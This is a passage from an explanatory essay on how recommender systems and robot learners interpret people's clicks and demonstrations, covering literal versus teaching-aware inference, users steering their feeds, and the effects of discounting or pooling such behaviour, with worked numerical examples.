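- A teaching-aware learner assumes that the person is teaching in this way, and responds as well as possible on that assumption.

(Milli and Dragan use "literal" and "pedagogic" for both people and machines.) Let U(person, learner) be the payoff that the two share. In any common-payoff game, the four pairings then rank as follows:

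U(teaching, teaching-aware) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(naive, literal) ≥ U(naive, teaching-aware)

The proof has one step for each inequality.

1. The teaching-aware learner is, by definition, the best response to a teaching person. A literal learner therefore can't do better with that person.
2. The teaching person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal learner as a naive person would.
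3. The literal learner is, by definition, the best response to a naive person. A teaching-aware learner therefore can't do better with that person.

An operator can mistakenly read a teacher literally or read a naive person as a teacher. The ranking shows that the second mistake is always at least as bad as the first, whatever the task. The proof holds even if the person doesn't teach well, as long as trying to teach doesn't make things worse.

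Milli and Dragan illustrate the two mistakes with a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The robot already knows the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a naive person is equally likely to take either route, while a teaching person always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

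Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden and sees the person take the pavement. A naive person would do this with probability 1 if the grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is allowed, so by Bayes' rule a literal robot puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. A teaching-aware robot puts it at 1, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if that were allowed. The literal robot is therefore less sure than it could be when the person is teaching. The teaching-aware robot's certainty is unjustified if the person is naive, because a naive person takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and the robot will then be wrong.

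Suppose the robot then has to choose its own route. Staying on the pavement is worth 0. Crossing the grass is worth -1 if it is forbidden, and either 3 or 10 if it is allowed, because it saves time. A literal robot that has seen someone take the pavement will still cross the grass, because even at the lower value, a 1/3 chance of gaining 3 outweighs a 2/3 chance of losing 1. A teaching-aware robot will stay on the pavement.

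| Person | Learner | Average payoff if crossing saves 3 | Average payoff if crossing saves 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching-aware | 1.5 | 5 |
| Teaching | Literal | 1 | 4.5 |
| Naive | Literal | 1 | 4.5 |
| Naive | Teaching-aware | 0.75 | 2.5 |

Both columns follow the ranking, but the better robot can differ between them when only some people teach. With teachers, the teaching-aware robot gains 0.5 in either column. With naive people, it loses 0.25 in the first column and 2 in the second. It is therefore the better choice if more than a third of people teach in the first column, but only if more than 80% do in the second. The theorem doesn't determine which column applies. It guarantees that the literal learner has the better worst case, which is a good reason to prefer that robot when nobody knows how many people are teaching.

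### A test with people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016). Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and excluded two for missing data. Participants moved across a grid of tiles to a goal worth ten points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible sets of rules. Participants knew which colors were safe. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group also earned money for the points a second person would score on a different grid after watching them.

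The teaching group went out of their way to step on several safe colours, and sometimes walked back and forth between them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. These routes didn't significantly reduce their own points. A standard algorithm that assumes nobody is teaching inferred the rules more accurately from the teaching group's routes than from the other group's, as we would expect from the second step of the proof.

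Milli and Dragan then measured how often a literal and a teaching-aware learner picked the right set of rules out of the eight. As the theorem predicts, the teaching-aware learner did significantly worse with naive people than the literal one did with teachers. The teaching-aware learner was designed for people who are trying to teach, but even with them it did slightly worse than the literal one, although that difference was not statistically significant.

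This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that the learner's model of teaching is correct. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the model, the teaching-aware learner did better. The real teachers must have behaved differently from the model, even though it was among the best in cognitive science and had been fitted to human demonstrations.

Part of the difference is that some people in the teaching group hardly taught. The naive model fit 89.7% of the naive group better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. In simulations where only 70% of people taught, the teaching-aware learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

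Milli and Dragan also tried modeling each person as a mixture, moving like a teacher some of the time but not always. An even mixture best fitted the group as a whole, and the teaching-aware learner was right 97% of the time with people simulated that way. Its accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated person had their own estimated mixture. Even 90% would have beaten the literal learner, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified. I think this is the strongest argument for literal reading, since an operator can't correct for departures it doesn't know about.

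### Why better prediction can mean worse inference

An obvious remedy is to give the teaching-aware learner a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan tried this with the mixture model, which predicted the teaching group's moves far better than either pure model, but the learner's guesses about the rules didn't improve. They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and yet be worse for inferring goals. Their example is abstract, but its numbers fit nine viewers of a video service:

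| | Open gossip | Skip gossip | Press "not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three viewers who want a mix | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six viewers who want less gossip | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose two models both describe the first group correctly. Model A also correctly predicts that a third of the second group skip and two thirds press the button. Model B swaps these fractions. Model A is the better predictor, and assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that model B does.

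Now suppose the learner has to infer what each viewer wants, starting from even odds. Only the three skips matter, because opening gossip and pressing the button are unambiguous under both models. Under model A, a skip is equally likely from either group, so the odds stay even, and the learner assigns a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125, to the true wishes of all three skippers. Under model B, a viewer who skips is twice as likely to want less gossip as not, and two of the three do want less. The learner therefore assigns their true wishes a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148. Model B is better for inferring wishes, even though it is the worse predictor.

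Model B does better partly by luck, because its error happens to offset the learner's wrong starting odds. The learner starts from even odds, but viewers who want less gossip are twice as common here. With the right odds, model A would do better. But even with the right odds, if both models are imperfect, the one that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring what a person wants. For example, a model might predict Ana's behaviour better because it captures how fast she scrolls on Mondays, while misreading the few skips that show what she wants. An operator who picks the model with the best click forecasts could easily pick that one.

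One alternative is to train a system to infer goals directly, as Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do in *Supervised Reward Inference*. Their method learns from examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, without a theory of whether people are teaching. It works well on simulated robot tasks, where researchers know the goals because they set them. A video service would need examples from viewers whose wishes it already knew and who behaved like everyone else. If people began to steer differently, those examples would be out of date.

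### An experiment that favoured modelling the teacher

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019) got a more encouraging result in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*. Ten students and researchers helped a program find a target word among 20 candidates by answering up to 15 yes-or-no questions about whether particular words were relevant to the target. Each participant did this for all 20 words with two versions of the program, without knowing which was which. One version took the answers literally, while the other allowed that the participant might be choosing answers to guide its next question. The second version found relevant words more efficiently, and the difference was significant (p < 0.01) after 12 questions.

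A learner that models the user as a teacher can need fewer questions. Suppose there are only two options, unrelated to each other, and the user prefers the first. A literal learner has to ask about each option several times, because an answer about one is no evidence about the other. If the learner can rely on the user to say yes only to the better option, one answer is enough.

The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain their results. The most important is probably that Peltola and colleagues' successful program treated each answer as a mixture of naive and teaching behaviour, and estimated the proportions as it went. They never tested a program that assumed every user was teaching on real people. In their simulations, such a program did markedly worse with naive users, while the mixture program did about as well as one that was told which kind of user it had. Using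 a mixture can't be the whole explanation, though, since it didn't help Milli and Dragan's learner.

Another difference is that answers in the word task only informed the program, and participants could win a cinema ticket for finding the target quickly. On the grid, people's moves also earned them points, so they had two things to think about. The word program also assumed that people plan only one question ahead, which leaves less room for error than a model of someone planning a whole route.

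Ordinary viewing is more like the grid than the word game, because people click mainly to watch something. Peltola and colleagues' result is more relevant to a short quiz for new users, where everyone knows the answers will shape the feed. Sporring (2026) similarly warns that a learner can lose the benefit of modelling its teachers if its assumptions about how they teach are wrong. The warning appears in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of research on software that learns from people's corrections to images.

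### The case for teaching-aware learners since 2025

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of criticism by arguing that a teaching-aware robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In their block-building example, a literal robot that starts by giving structure A a 25% probability will build B whatever the person does, while a teaching-aware robot builds A for anyone who puts a block at the side.

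That control comes with more errors for naive people. For a naive person who wants B, the side and the top are equally good, so half of these people will put the block at the side and get A. Suppose the robot's starting belief is accurate and a quarter of people want A. The literal robot then builds the right structure for 75% of people, whether they teach or not. The teaching-aware robot is right for all the teachers but for only 62.5% of the naive people, so it does better overall if more than a third of people teach. The argument from control still has some force, because a naive person who gets the wrong structure from the teaching-aware robot can learn to signal differently next time, while no signal would get A from the literal robot.

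Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that their method is optimal only where people can indicate any goal without giving anything up. That condition doesn't hold for Ana, who gives up a clip she would enjoy. They also tested the method only in simulation, so their tests don't show how well it works when real teachers depart from the model, as Milli and Dragan found they do.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for using simple learners. In its model, a person and an assistant interact over many rounds. The person changes strategy only rarely, and the assistant adapts using any of a range of standard methods, which don't have to include a model of the person. Over time, their average payoff approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption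 about computational difficulty, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction. But the assistant in this model sees the shared payoff after every round, whereas a video service doesn't see whether Ana thought her evening was well spent. The model also requires the person to do some demanding calculations.

Milli and Dragan also suggest helping people teach, perhaps by making the learner simpler. Two recent studies tested ways of telling people what a learner has understood. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), 30 people taught a program a rule for sorting cards. One version of the program estimated what its teacher thought it had learned. When the teacher seemed to be mistaken, the program named the point it was still uncertain about. With this version, people chose more informative cards, but their sessions weren't significantly shorter and they felt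 no more confident.

In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) had 101 people take turns with a simulated second teacher, so each person's idea of what the learner had learned kept going out of date. The learner's final estimate of the goal was best when it gave people whatever information would most improve that idea, compared with giving a general summary of what it had learned or saying nothing. When only the progress from participants' own teaching was counted, the tailored statements were better than silence but not better than the summary. A video service could therefore start with a summary, such as "Gossip is 25% of your feed because you open 20% of gossip clips and 60% of documentaries."

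### What a literal learner does for Ana

A literal learner that divides Ana's feed in proportion to her click rates gives her the 25% gossip she is aiming for. A teaching-aware learner with a perfect model of how she chose her clicks would give her the same feed. The first inequality in the ranking is therefore a tie in her case, except that a teaching-aware learner might need fewer refusals to reach that feed.

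An imperfect learner could do much worse. Suppose the learner starts with even odds that Ana wants a quarter of her feed to be gossip or wants none. Someone who wants a quarter opens one gossip clip in five, and someone who wants none never opens one. If Ana skips a clip, a literal learner raises the probability that she wants none to 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56%. A learner that expects anyone who wants some gossip to signal this by opening the first clip would raise the probability to 100% and permanently remove gossip from her feed.

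The saving in effort is still an advantage. With a literal learner, Ana has to keep skipping three quarters of the gossip clips she would otherwise open, for as long as she wants this feed. If she stops, the learner will take her new clicks literally too.

She also has to understand the rule. Suppose she believes that gossip's share of the feed equals the share of gossip clips she opens. To get 25% gossip, she would open 25% of the gossip clips and keep opening 40% of the documentaries, as she does on impulse. The service would then give her 25/(25 + 40), or 38% gossip. A literal learner is easier to understand than one that tries to infer her intentions, but that only helps her if someone tells her how the literal one works.

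### Where the theorem stops

The ranking applies only if the person and the learner share a payoff. If the platform is paid for viewing time, they don't share one, so the theorem doesn't show which reading serves Ana better.

Wrong beliefs about the algorithm can break the second step of the proof, which assumes that trying to teach doesn't make things worse. Although Ben is wrong about the rule, his restraint gives him 25% gossip instead of 67%, which is closer to the 40% he wants. But if he wanted 60%, the same steering would move him from 7 percentage points above his target to 35 below it. Steering would then make things worse, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that reading him literally is the safer mistake.

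The third step assumes that the literal learner is the best response to naive behaviour, and conflict within the person can break that assumption. If the payoff is what Ana endorses, her service's rule is not the best response. It gives her 67% gossip when she clicks on impulse, and a learner that allowed for temptation could do better with the same clicks. The second step still holds, because the 25% she gets by steering is closer to what she wants, so she is right to steer. But when she is too tired to steer, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a literal reading is better for her than a teaching-aware one.

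The operator can limit the damage by averaging over a longer period. Suppose Ana steers on six evenings a week and clicks on impulse on the seventh. She sees the same number of clips of each kind every evening. A literal learner that used only the latest evening would give her 67% gossip after each lapse. One that averaged over the week would record click rates of about 29% for gossip and 57% for documentaries, and would give her 33% gossip. But if Ana really changed her mind about gossip, her feed would take a week to catch up.

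## Correcting for steering, and what the correction undoes

A literal learner gives Ana a feed that suits her, but her click record is a poor guide to anything else. Her 20% click rate on gossip is a response to the current rule for dividing the feed. If the operator changes the rule, she has reason to click differently, and any forecast that relies on the 20% will be wrong. This is the best argument for discounting, and an operator can accept it without respecting Ana's wishes any less.

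Likes are just as hard to interpret. If a music service tests a new algorithm and finds that listeners press "like" twice as often, it would normally launch the algorithm. But as Cen and colleagues point out, listeners may enjoy the new selection less and be pressing "like" to push the algorithm towards something else. Someone who enjoys 60 songs in 100 might press "like" on five of them, while someone who enjoys only 20 might press it on ten in the hope of getting more songs they enjoy. In the music-player experiment, participants' beliefs about the algorithm changed how often they pressed "like", even though the songs came from the same pool.

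Tests can mislead for reasons other than steering. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes tests at the games platform Roblox. A new thumbnail format made no significant difference in trials on some of the users, but analyses after each launch found an improvement. Two plausible reasons are that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, and that the recommender learned from clicks on the new ones. The paper reports no effect sizes, though, and a comparison before and after launch can pick up unrelated changes. In the sleep-campaign experiment by Luo and colleagues, the recommender had apparently shown some users so few celebrity videos that it could not learn from their ordinary clicks that they wanted more. A failed forecast therefore doesn't prove that users were steering, and an operator who assumes it does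 may discount behaviour that was naive.

### A game between a viewer and a platform

In their 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues analyse steering as a repeated game with two players. It goes as follows:

1. The platform commits to an algorithm and to a set of user models, which are the types of user it believes exist.
2. The user, who knows both, chooses a strategy, meaning a probability of each response to each item.
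3. In every round, the platform recommends an item, the user responds, and both collect a payoff.
4. The platform updates its belief about the user's type by Bayes' rule, and the next recommendation depends on the new belief.

In this version, strategic users care only about their long-run payoff minus the effort of departing from naive behaviour, so a platform can't prevent steering by waiting a month before it uses new clicks. The assumption that users know the algorithm is unrealistic, but the authors expect the problems they find to be worse when users are mistaken about it.

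Their main example is a film service that sorts viewers into horror fans, comedy fans and people who like everything. The figures here are illustrative. The service has 100 horror films and 100 comedies. It predicts that horror fans will click on 75% of horror films and no comedies, that comedy fans will do the reverse, and that people who like everything will click on 75% of all films. It earns a point for every click.

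Dan enjoys 75 of the horror films and 50 of the comedies, so he fits none of the types. He gains a point when he clicks on a film he enjoys and loses one when he clicks on a film he doesn't.

Suppose the service starts by treating the three types as equally likely, and Dan clicks on a horror film. A comedy fan would never do that, so he must be either a horror fan or someone who likes everything. He then skips a comedy. A horror fan would always skip it, and someone who likes everything would skip it 25% of the time, so the odds that Dan is a horror fan become 4 to 1, or 80%. A second skipped comedy makes them 16 to 1, or 94%. But a single click on a comedy would permanently rule out "horror fan".

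If Dan clicks naively, he soon clicks on a comedy, and the service classifies him as liking everything and shows him equal amounts of comedy and horror. He enjoys 62.5% of what he sees. If he refuses every comedy, including the half he would have enjoyed, the service classifies him as a horror fan and shows him 99% horror. He then enjoys and clicks on 99% × 75%, or about 74%, of his recommendations, which leaves both him and the service better off.

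### When steering helps the platform

In this example, the service gets at least as many clicks from Dan when he steers as when he doesn't, provided it keeps the same algorithm. When Dan clicks naively, he enjoys every film he clicks on, so his payoff equals the service's. He steers only if that raises his own payoff, and the service's payoff is never below his, because clicks he regrets subtract from his score but add to the service's. Cen and colleagues prove a similar result for any platform whose payoff is identical to the user's, which fits the earlier finding that a literal learner does well with someone who shares its goal.

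The argument fails for Ana if the operator earns money from clicks. An impulsive click on gossip earns the operator as much as any other click, even though it doesn't serve her considered wishes. If her feed were 67% gossip and she showed no restraint, she would click on 67% of what she saw. With her present feed and habits, she clicks on 50%. Such an operator therefore gets a quarter fewer clicks from her because she steers, which is a reason to scrutinize any scientific-sounding case for correcting her.

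### Forecasts that fail

Suppose the film service considers showing films it labels toxic only a tenth as often, and the labels happen to fall on the 75 horror films Dan likes and the 50 comedies he dislikes. The service has classified him as a horror fan, and its model assumes that a horror fan clicks on 75% of horror films, regardless of which ones they are.

If Dan kept posing as a horror fan, he would enjoy only 23% of his recommendations, because most of what remained would be horror he dislikes. So he starts refusing horror and clicking on comedies. The service then classifies him as a comedy fan and shows him mostly comedies, few of which are the toxic ones he dislikes.

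| | Share of recommendations Dan clicks on |
|---|---|
| Old algorithm, forecast from his record | 74.3% |
| Old algorithm, actual | 74.3% |
| New algorithm, forecast from his record | 73.7% |
| New algorithm, actual | 90.4% |

The service's model passes every test on the old algorithm. It predicts that the change would slightly reduce clicks, so a service that trusted it might well abandon a change that would have benefited everyone.

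The labels are contrived, as they are in the original proof. But Cen and colleagues also prove more generally that a forecast from steered data can be wrong by nearly as much as any forecast could be, even when the platform has very detailed user models and the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one. (This assumes that the variability of the platform's payoff hardly depends on its beliefs.) If users are naive and the models are detailed enough, the platform can forecast as precisely as it likes for any algorithm that treats similar users similarly. For steered data, Cen and colleagues show that some user and some new algorithm will produce the failure, but not how common such users are. Nobody seems to have measured that on a real service.

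In this example, discounting Dan's steering makes the forecast worse. Suppose the service recovers his naive behaviour perfectly and learns that he would click on 75% of horror films and 50% of comedies, and on which ones. If it then assumes he will behave naively under the new algorithm, it forecasts that he will click on 66% of recommendations, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected forecast was. Discounting his steering reveals what Dan likes, but to forecast correctly the service also has to work out how he will steer the new algorithm.

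### Why a better user model can make things worse

Including more types of user in the model normally helps a platform when users are naive, but it can hurt the platform when people steer.

Suppose Dan likes 50 of the horror films and one comedy, and the service expects horror fans to click on 99% of horror. He skips the one comedy he likes, so the service classifies him as a horror fan, and he clicks on about 50% of what it shows him. An engineer notices that he skips far more horror than a horror fan should, and adds a fourth type, "samplers", who click on half of everything. A sampler is 50 times as likely as a horror fan to skip a given horror film, while a horror fan is only about twice as likely as a sampler to click on it. Dan's skips therefore lead the service to reclassify him as a sampler. It then shows him equal numbers of horror films and comedies, and his click rate falls to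 25.5%.

He could still pass for a horror fan by clicking on about 85 of every 100 horror films, but 35 of those clicks would be on films he dislikes. Overall, he would enjoy this less than just clicking on what he likes, so he gives up pretending. The new type describes his behaviour more accurately, but it also removes his only means of getting a decent feed. For this reason, Cen and colleagues warn against assuming that more elaborate models will solve steering.

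### What discounting does to Ana

By design, discounting takes away Ana's means of controlling her feed. If the operator learns her naive click rates, it can multiply her gossip clicks by 4 and her documentary clicks by two thirds. This turns her rates of 20% and 60% back into 80% and 40%, and her feed returns to 67% gossip. The estimate is correct, but using it cancels a choice she made on purpose and kept up for weeks.

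The correction may not even produce the clicks the operator expects. If Ana keeps refusing gossip at the same rate, she will click on only 33% of the new feed, down from 50%. If she gives in, she will click on 67%. An operator who earns money from clicks therefore gains from the correction only if it wears her down enough that she gives in on more than half of her evenings.

She can also respond by refusing more gossip clips. With the operator's multipliers in place, she can get back to 25% gossip by opening one gossip clip in 30 instead of one in five. If the operator notices the change and recalculates, the multiplier for gossip rises from 4 to 24, and she has to cut down to one clip in 180. Each round makes her evenings more tedious and her record less informative, and neither side gains anything.

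If the operator could always recover Ana's naive click rates perfectly, no pattern of clicking would affect her feed, and she would have to find another way to change it. Some respondents to the survey by Cen and colleagues keep separate accounts for different moods, and others play music they don't care for so that their earlier listening will stop affecting their recommendations. Ana could try either method or leave the service.

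Switching to hidden signals works only until people find out about them. One respondent already clicks away quickly from unwanted items because "I do not want to linger too long". The experiment provided weak evidence that people who heard that listening time mattered began to vary it more from song to song (p = 0.06). Each hidden signal that users discover also gives them another reason to distrust the service, and therefore to steer what it learns about them.

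### Lenders have a better case

Designers of some systems have good reason to prevent manipulation. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, study lending apps that decide how much credit to offer based on how people use their phones. Borrowers learn which habits raise their limits and adopt them. The usual response is to keep the rule secret and retrain it from time to time. In simulations, this often performed poorly, and sometimes the rule and the borrowers' behavior kept changing in response to each other without ever stabilizing.

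Their alternative is to estimate in advance how hard each habit is to fake. In the model, changing a habit by x units costs a person cx²/2. If each extra unit raises their score by b, they will change the habit by b/c units, so doubling the weight on a habit doubles the faking. A lender can't correct for this by subtracting the same amount from everyone, because c differs between people. The same record can come from a wealthy person or from a poorer one who finds faking easy. The method gives less weight to habits that are easy to fake.

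Björkegren and colleagues tested the new method with 1,557 people in Kenya. They first paid participants to change particular phone habits, to measure how hard each was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use led the app to classify them as, for example, high earners. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average, and that of the new method by about 8%.

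This is good evidence that correction can work, but a lender's situation differs crucially from a video service's. A person's income doesn't depend on what they would like the app to believe, so someone who poses as a high earner causes an error, and somebody else may have to pay for it. The service behind Ana's feed, by contrast, is mostly trying to find out what she would like it to do. The method also needs people whose true answers the researchers already know, and the operator of a feed has no such list of what its users endorse.

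Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation can even improve a lender's predictions if it is easier for the people the lender wants to identify than for others. Ana's restraint may be informative in a similar way, since someone who didn't care about documentaries would hardly bother to hold back.

### An algorithm that gives people no reason to steer

Cen and colleagues recommend a different approach, which is to remove the reasons for steering. They call an algorithm "κ-trustworthy" for a given user if it meets two conditions:

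1. The user's payoff from the best available steering is no higher than their payoff from naive behaviour.
2. The user's payoff from naive behaviour is at least κ (the Greek letter kappa), a minimum that somebody has to choose.

Both payoffs are long-run averages. If the platform's belief could settle in more than one place, the definition uses the one that is worst for the user.

Ben's case shows why both conditions are necessary. He wants 40% of his feed to be gossip. We can define his payoff as 100 minus the number of percentage points by which the feed misses that target, ignoring the effort of steering for now.

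| Rule | Gossip if Ben clicks freely | Payoff if he clicks freely | Best payoff if he steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to click rates | 67% | 73 | 100 |
| Proportional, but never more than 40% gossip | 40% | 100 | 100 |
| No gossip for anybody | 0% | 60 | 60 |

The proportional rule fails the first condition, because Ben gains 27 points by steering. The other two rules meet it. Both are *strategyproof* for Ben, meaning he can't get a better result by misreporting what he wants. But banning gossip removes his reason to steer only by making every option equally bad, and it fails the second condition if κ is above 60.

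The definition subtracts the effort of steering from its payoff, so a platform could meet the first condition by making steering more tiring. If refusing clips took 30 points of effort, steering would leave Ben with 70 points, less than the 73 he gets by clicking freely. The proportional rule would then meet the first condition even though it still gave him far more gossip than he wants. Cen and colleagues advise platforms to reduce the gain from steering, but only the choice of κ prevents them from making it more tiring instead.

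The definition also fits Ana less well than Ben, because the model uses the same payoff to define naive behaviour and to measure how well the feed serves someone over time. Ana's impulses and considered wishes conflict, so a single payoff can't represent both. If the operator measures her payoff by how close the feed is to the 25% she wants, a trustworthy service would give her 25% even when she clicked on impulse. It would also have to give Ben 40%. But their impulses are the same, so if both clicked on impulse, their records would match. Any rule that used only clicks would then give them the same feed, and at least one of them would have a reason to steer.

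The operator therefore needs information besides clicks. Cen and colleagues suggest letting people choose among several algorithms and give feedback easily. Boutilier and colleagues expect people to put less effort into manipulating a recommender that explains itself and lets them state their preferences.

A narrower remedy is to promise that certain clicks won't count. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models new users who, in an initial phase, choose what to consume with later recommendations in mind. According to a summary from the Linde Institute, one of the paper's proposals is to tell users that the service won't base recommendations on content that everybody likes. People could then watch a hit without worrying about how it will affect their recommendations. The promise wouldn't help Ana with gossip that appeals only to some viewers, and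 it works only if users believe it.

### Estimating naive behaviour without serving it

An operator who estimates that Ana would open 80% of gossip clips on impulse doesn't have to show her more gossip. The operator can use the estimate only for measurement and choose what to show her based on her own clicks. The case for discounting is much stronger when the estimate is kept separate from the choice of what to show, because most good reasons for wanting the estimate don't involve changing her feed.

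| Use of the estimate | Why the raw record isn't enough | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the first days of a new algorithm | Nobody has learned to steer it yet | The feed they steered towards, until the launch |
| Deciding whether a rise in likes means more enjoyment | Some likes may be attempts to change the feed | No change |
| Preparing for evenings when Ana gives in | Her 20% click rate hides how tempting gossip is | About 25% gossip, but not next to a documentary late at night |
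| Detecting false claims in lending or fraud | The person gains from an error that costs somebody else | A decision that uses the corrected estimate |

The operator overrides what a person was trying to achieve only in lending and fraud detection. Preparing for tired evenings does affect Ana's feed, but in the direction she has chosen. The operator should tell her about it.

A forecast from naive behaviour soon becomes inaccurate, as Dan's 66% shows, so the operator has to measure again once people have learned how the new algorithm works. Zheng and Zhao recommend launching in stages, including one in which half the users have the new algorithm, and checking whether the measured effect grows. They developed this method for other kinds of feedback, but it would also give people time to adjust their steering. They also suggest training each version only on data from its own users. This would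 keep responses to the old algorithm out of the new one's training data, though they warn that it can be too expensive at scale.

The best source for the estimate is a row of random items in which clicks don't affect later recommendations, like the one proposed earlier for testing whether people steer. An estimate of what Ana finds hardest to resist is valuable to anyone who earns money from her clicks, so the operator's promise is more credible if the team that ranks her feed can't access the data.

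An operator who does serve corrected feeds should watch for people clicking less than the correction predicts. If it predicts that Ana will click on 67% of her new feed and she clicks on 33%, she is still refusing gossip, and the operator has made her choice harder to carry out without changing it. Another warning sign is that people refuse more after each recalculation, as Ana does when she goes from clicking on one gossip clip in five to one in 30. A rise in second accounts, private browsing or requests to reset a profile would also be worrying. Any of these could have an innocent cause, such as a dull month for gossip. The operator can check by leaving the correction off for a randomly chosen group of users. If refusals increase only among people whose feeds are corrected, the correction is the likely cause.

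## Serving many people whose data are pooled

On most services, Ana's clicks also affect what other people see, because recommenders widely use *collaborative filtering*, which predicts one person's tastes from the recorded behaviour of people who resemble them. Everyone still gets their own feed, unlike in group decisions that produce one result. But when Ana withholds a click to change her own feed, the recommender also uses that as evidence about people who may not want what she wants.

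Suppose Eva joins the video service and opens a few documentaries. She hasn't yet seen any gossip, so the service estimates her click rates by averaging those of 100 viewers who like the same documentaries. All 100 have Ana's impulses, and some steer the recommender as she does.

| Similar viewers who steer | Average click rate, gossip | Average click rate, documentaries | Gossip in Eva's first feed |
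|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 79.4% | 40.2% | 66% |
| Half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 20% | 60% | 25% |

One person's steering hardly affects Eva, but when 50 people steer, she sees a quarter less gossip. That helps her if, like them, she is drawn to gossip but wants less of it, because they have already done some of the steering for her. If she is happy with her taste for gossip, she starts with too little of it and can't know why.

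When many people steer in different directions, their effects largely cancel out. If 400 people each move their click rate on some topic by 20 percentage points, up or down at random, the average typically moves by about one point (20/√400). If they all move it down, the average falls by 20 points, however many people there are. Click rates on gossip also have more room to fall than to rise. Someone who opens 80% of gossip clips on impulse can add at most 20 points, so it takes three such people to offset Ana.

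Some evidence suggests that people would steer a recommender in the same direction. Haupt and colleagues asked 100 American TikTok users what they would watch if they wanted to see less make-up content. Most chose football in one scenario and weightlifting in another, and more than half explained their choices in such scenarios by traditional ideas about gender. If many people acted on these ideas, the pooled data would show football fans avoiding make-up, so someone who likes both would be shown less of one.

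Dan's steering also looks less harmless once data are pooled. By refusing comedies he would have enjoyed, he got a better feed and the film service got more clicks. But Cen and colleagues modelled one user at a time, with viewer types that the service had fixed in advance. If the service instead learned its types from many people like Dan, its model would predict that horror fans never click on comedies. A newcomer who loves horror could then lose the horror feed by clicking on a single comedy.

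### How pooling loses minority tastes

Pooling data can hide a taste even when nobody steers the recommender. Suppose ten people each rate a popular item 1 and a niche item 0, and four others do the reverse. To predict missing ratings, a recommender often summarises the ratings table as a few patterns, each describing items that people tend to like together. Because these two groups have no tastes in common, the strength of each group's pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is √10 (about 3.2) for the larger group and √4 (2) for the smaller.

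If the summary can keep only one pattern, the best choice is the popular one, which leaves a total squared error of 4 rather than 10. The summary then predicts that nobody is interested in the niche item, including the four people who rated it 1. This example simplifies a model by Fedorova and colleagues, in which the service breaks ties in favour of popular items. The service therefore recommends the popular item to those four people, who don't want it.

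Real services keep many patterns, but they still have to stop somewhere. In the model, the service keeps every pattern above a threshold, which is high if it can't afford to collect much data. Gaps in the data can have the same effect. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with ten users and ten items, in which two of the users each like one item that nobody else likes. If the service happens to miss just those two ratings out of 100, the simplest way to complete the table fills them with zeros, and a fifth of the users get poor recommendations. (Other completions are equally simple by the paper's main measure, so this is a risk and not a certainty.)

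The four niche fans could get the service to keep their pattern by exaggerating their ratings. If the threshold is 2.5 and each rates the niche item 1.3 instead of 1, the strength of their pattern rises to √(4 × 1.3²) = 2.6, which is above the threshold.

### Exaggerating a difference

Haupt and colleagues show that people in a minority can have reason to exaggerate their preferences even when the service wants exactly what its users want. In their model of new users, the service assumes that early clicks reflect true preferences, then chooses one type of content to recommend to each person. The types are content the majority prefers, content the minority prefers, and mainstream content that both groups mostly like.

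The paper describes an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. The majority clicks naively. Members of the minority click on everything in their own category, including items they don't like, and skip all mainstream content, most of which they would enjoy.

A music service can illustrate why they skip it. Suppose 40 of every 100 new listeners are folk fans, and everybody likes 90% of pop songs. One of these new folk fans has heard only one song so far, a pop song she likes.

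- If other folk fans click naively, her response to the song tells the service nothing. The probability that she is a folk fan stays at 40% whether she clicks or not.
- If other folk fans skip all pop, a click convinces the service that she isn't one of them. If she skips the song, she could be one of the 40 folk fans or one of the 6 other listeners who happened to dislike it, so the probability rises to 40/46, or 87%.

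Each folk fan therefore has reason to skip pop because the others do. They all give up songs they would enjoy, and a folk fan who clicks on a pop song without knowing about the habit gets the wrong recommendations. The majority is harmed less, since 6 of the 60 other listeners get folk songs they didn't want.

Haupt and colleagues go further and state a theorem that each member of the minority would be at least as well off if the other members clicked naively. This seems too strong. In the music example, skipping the first pop song identifies someone as a folk fan only because other folk fans skip pop too. One of the paper's own examples has a similar trade-off, where ignoring mainstream clicks improves the minority's early experience but worsens its later recommendations.

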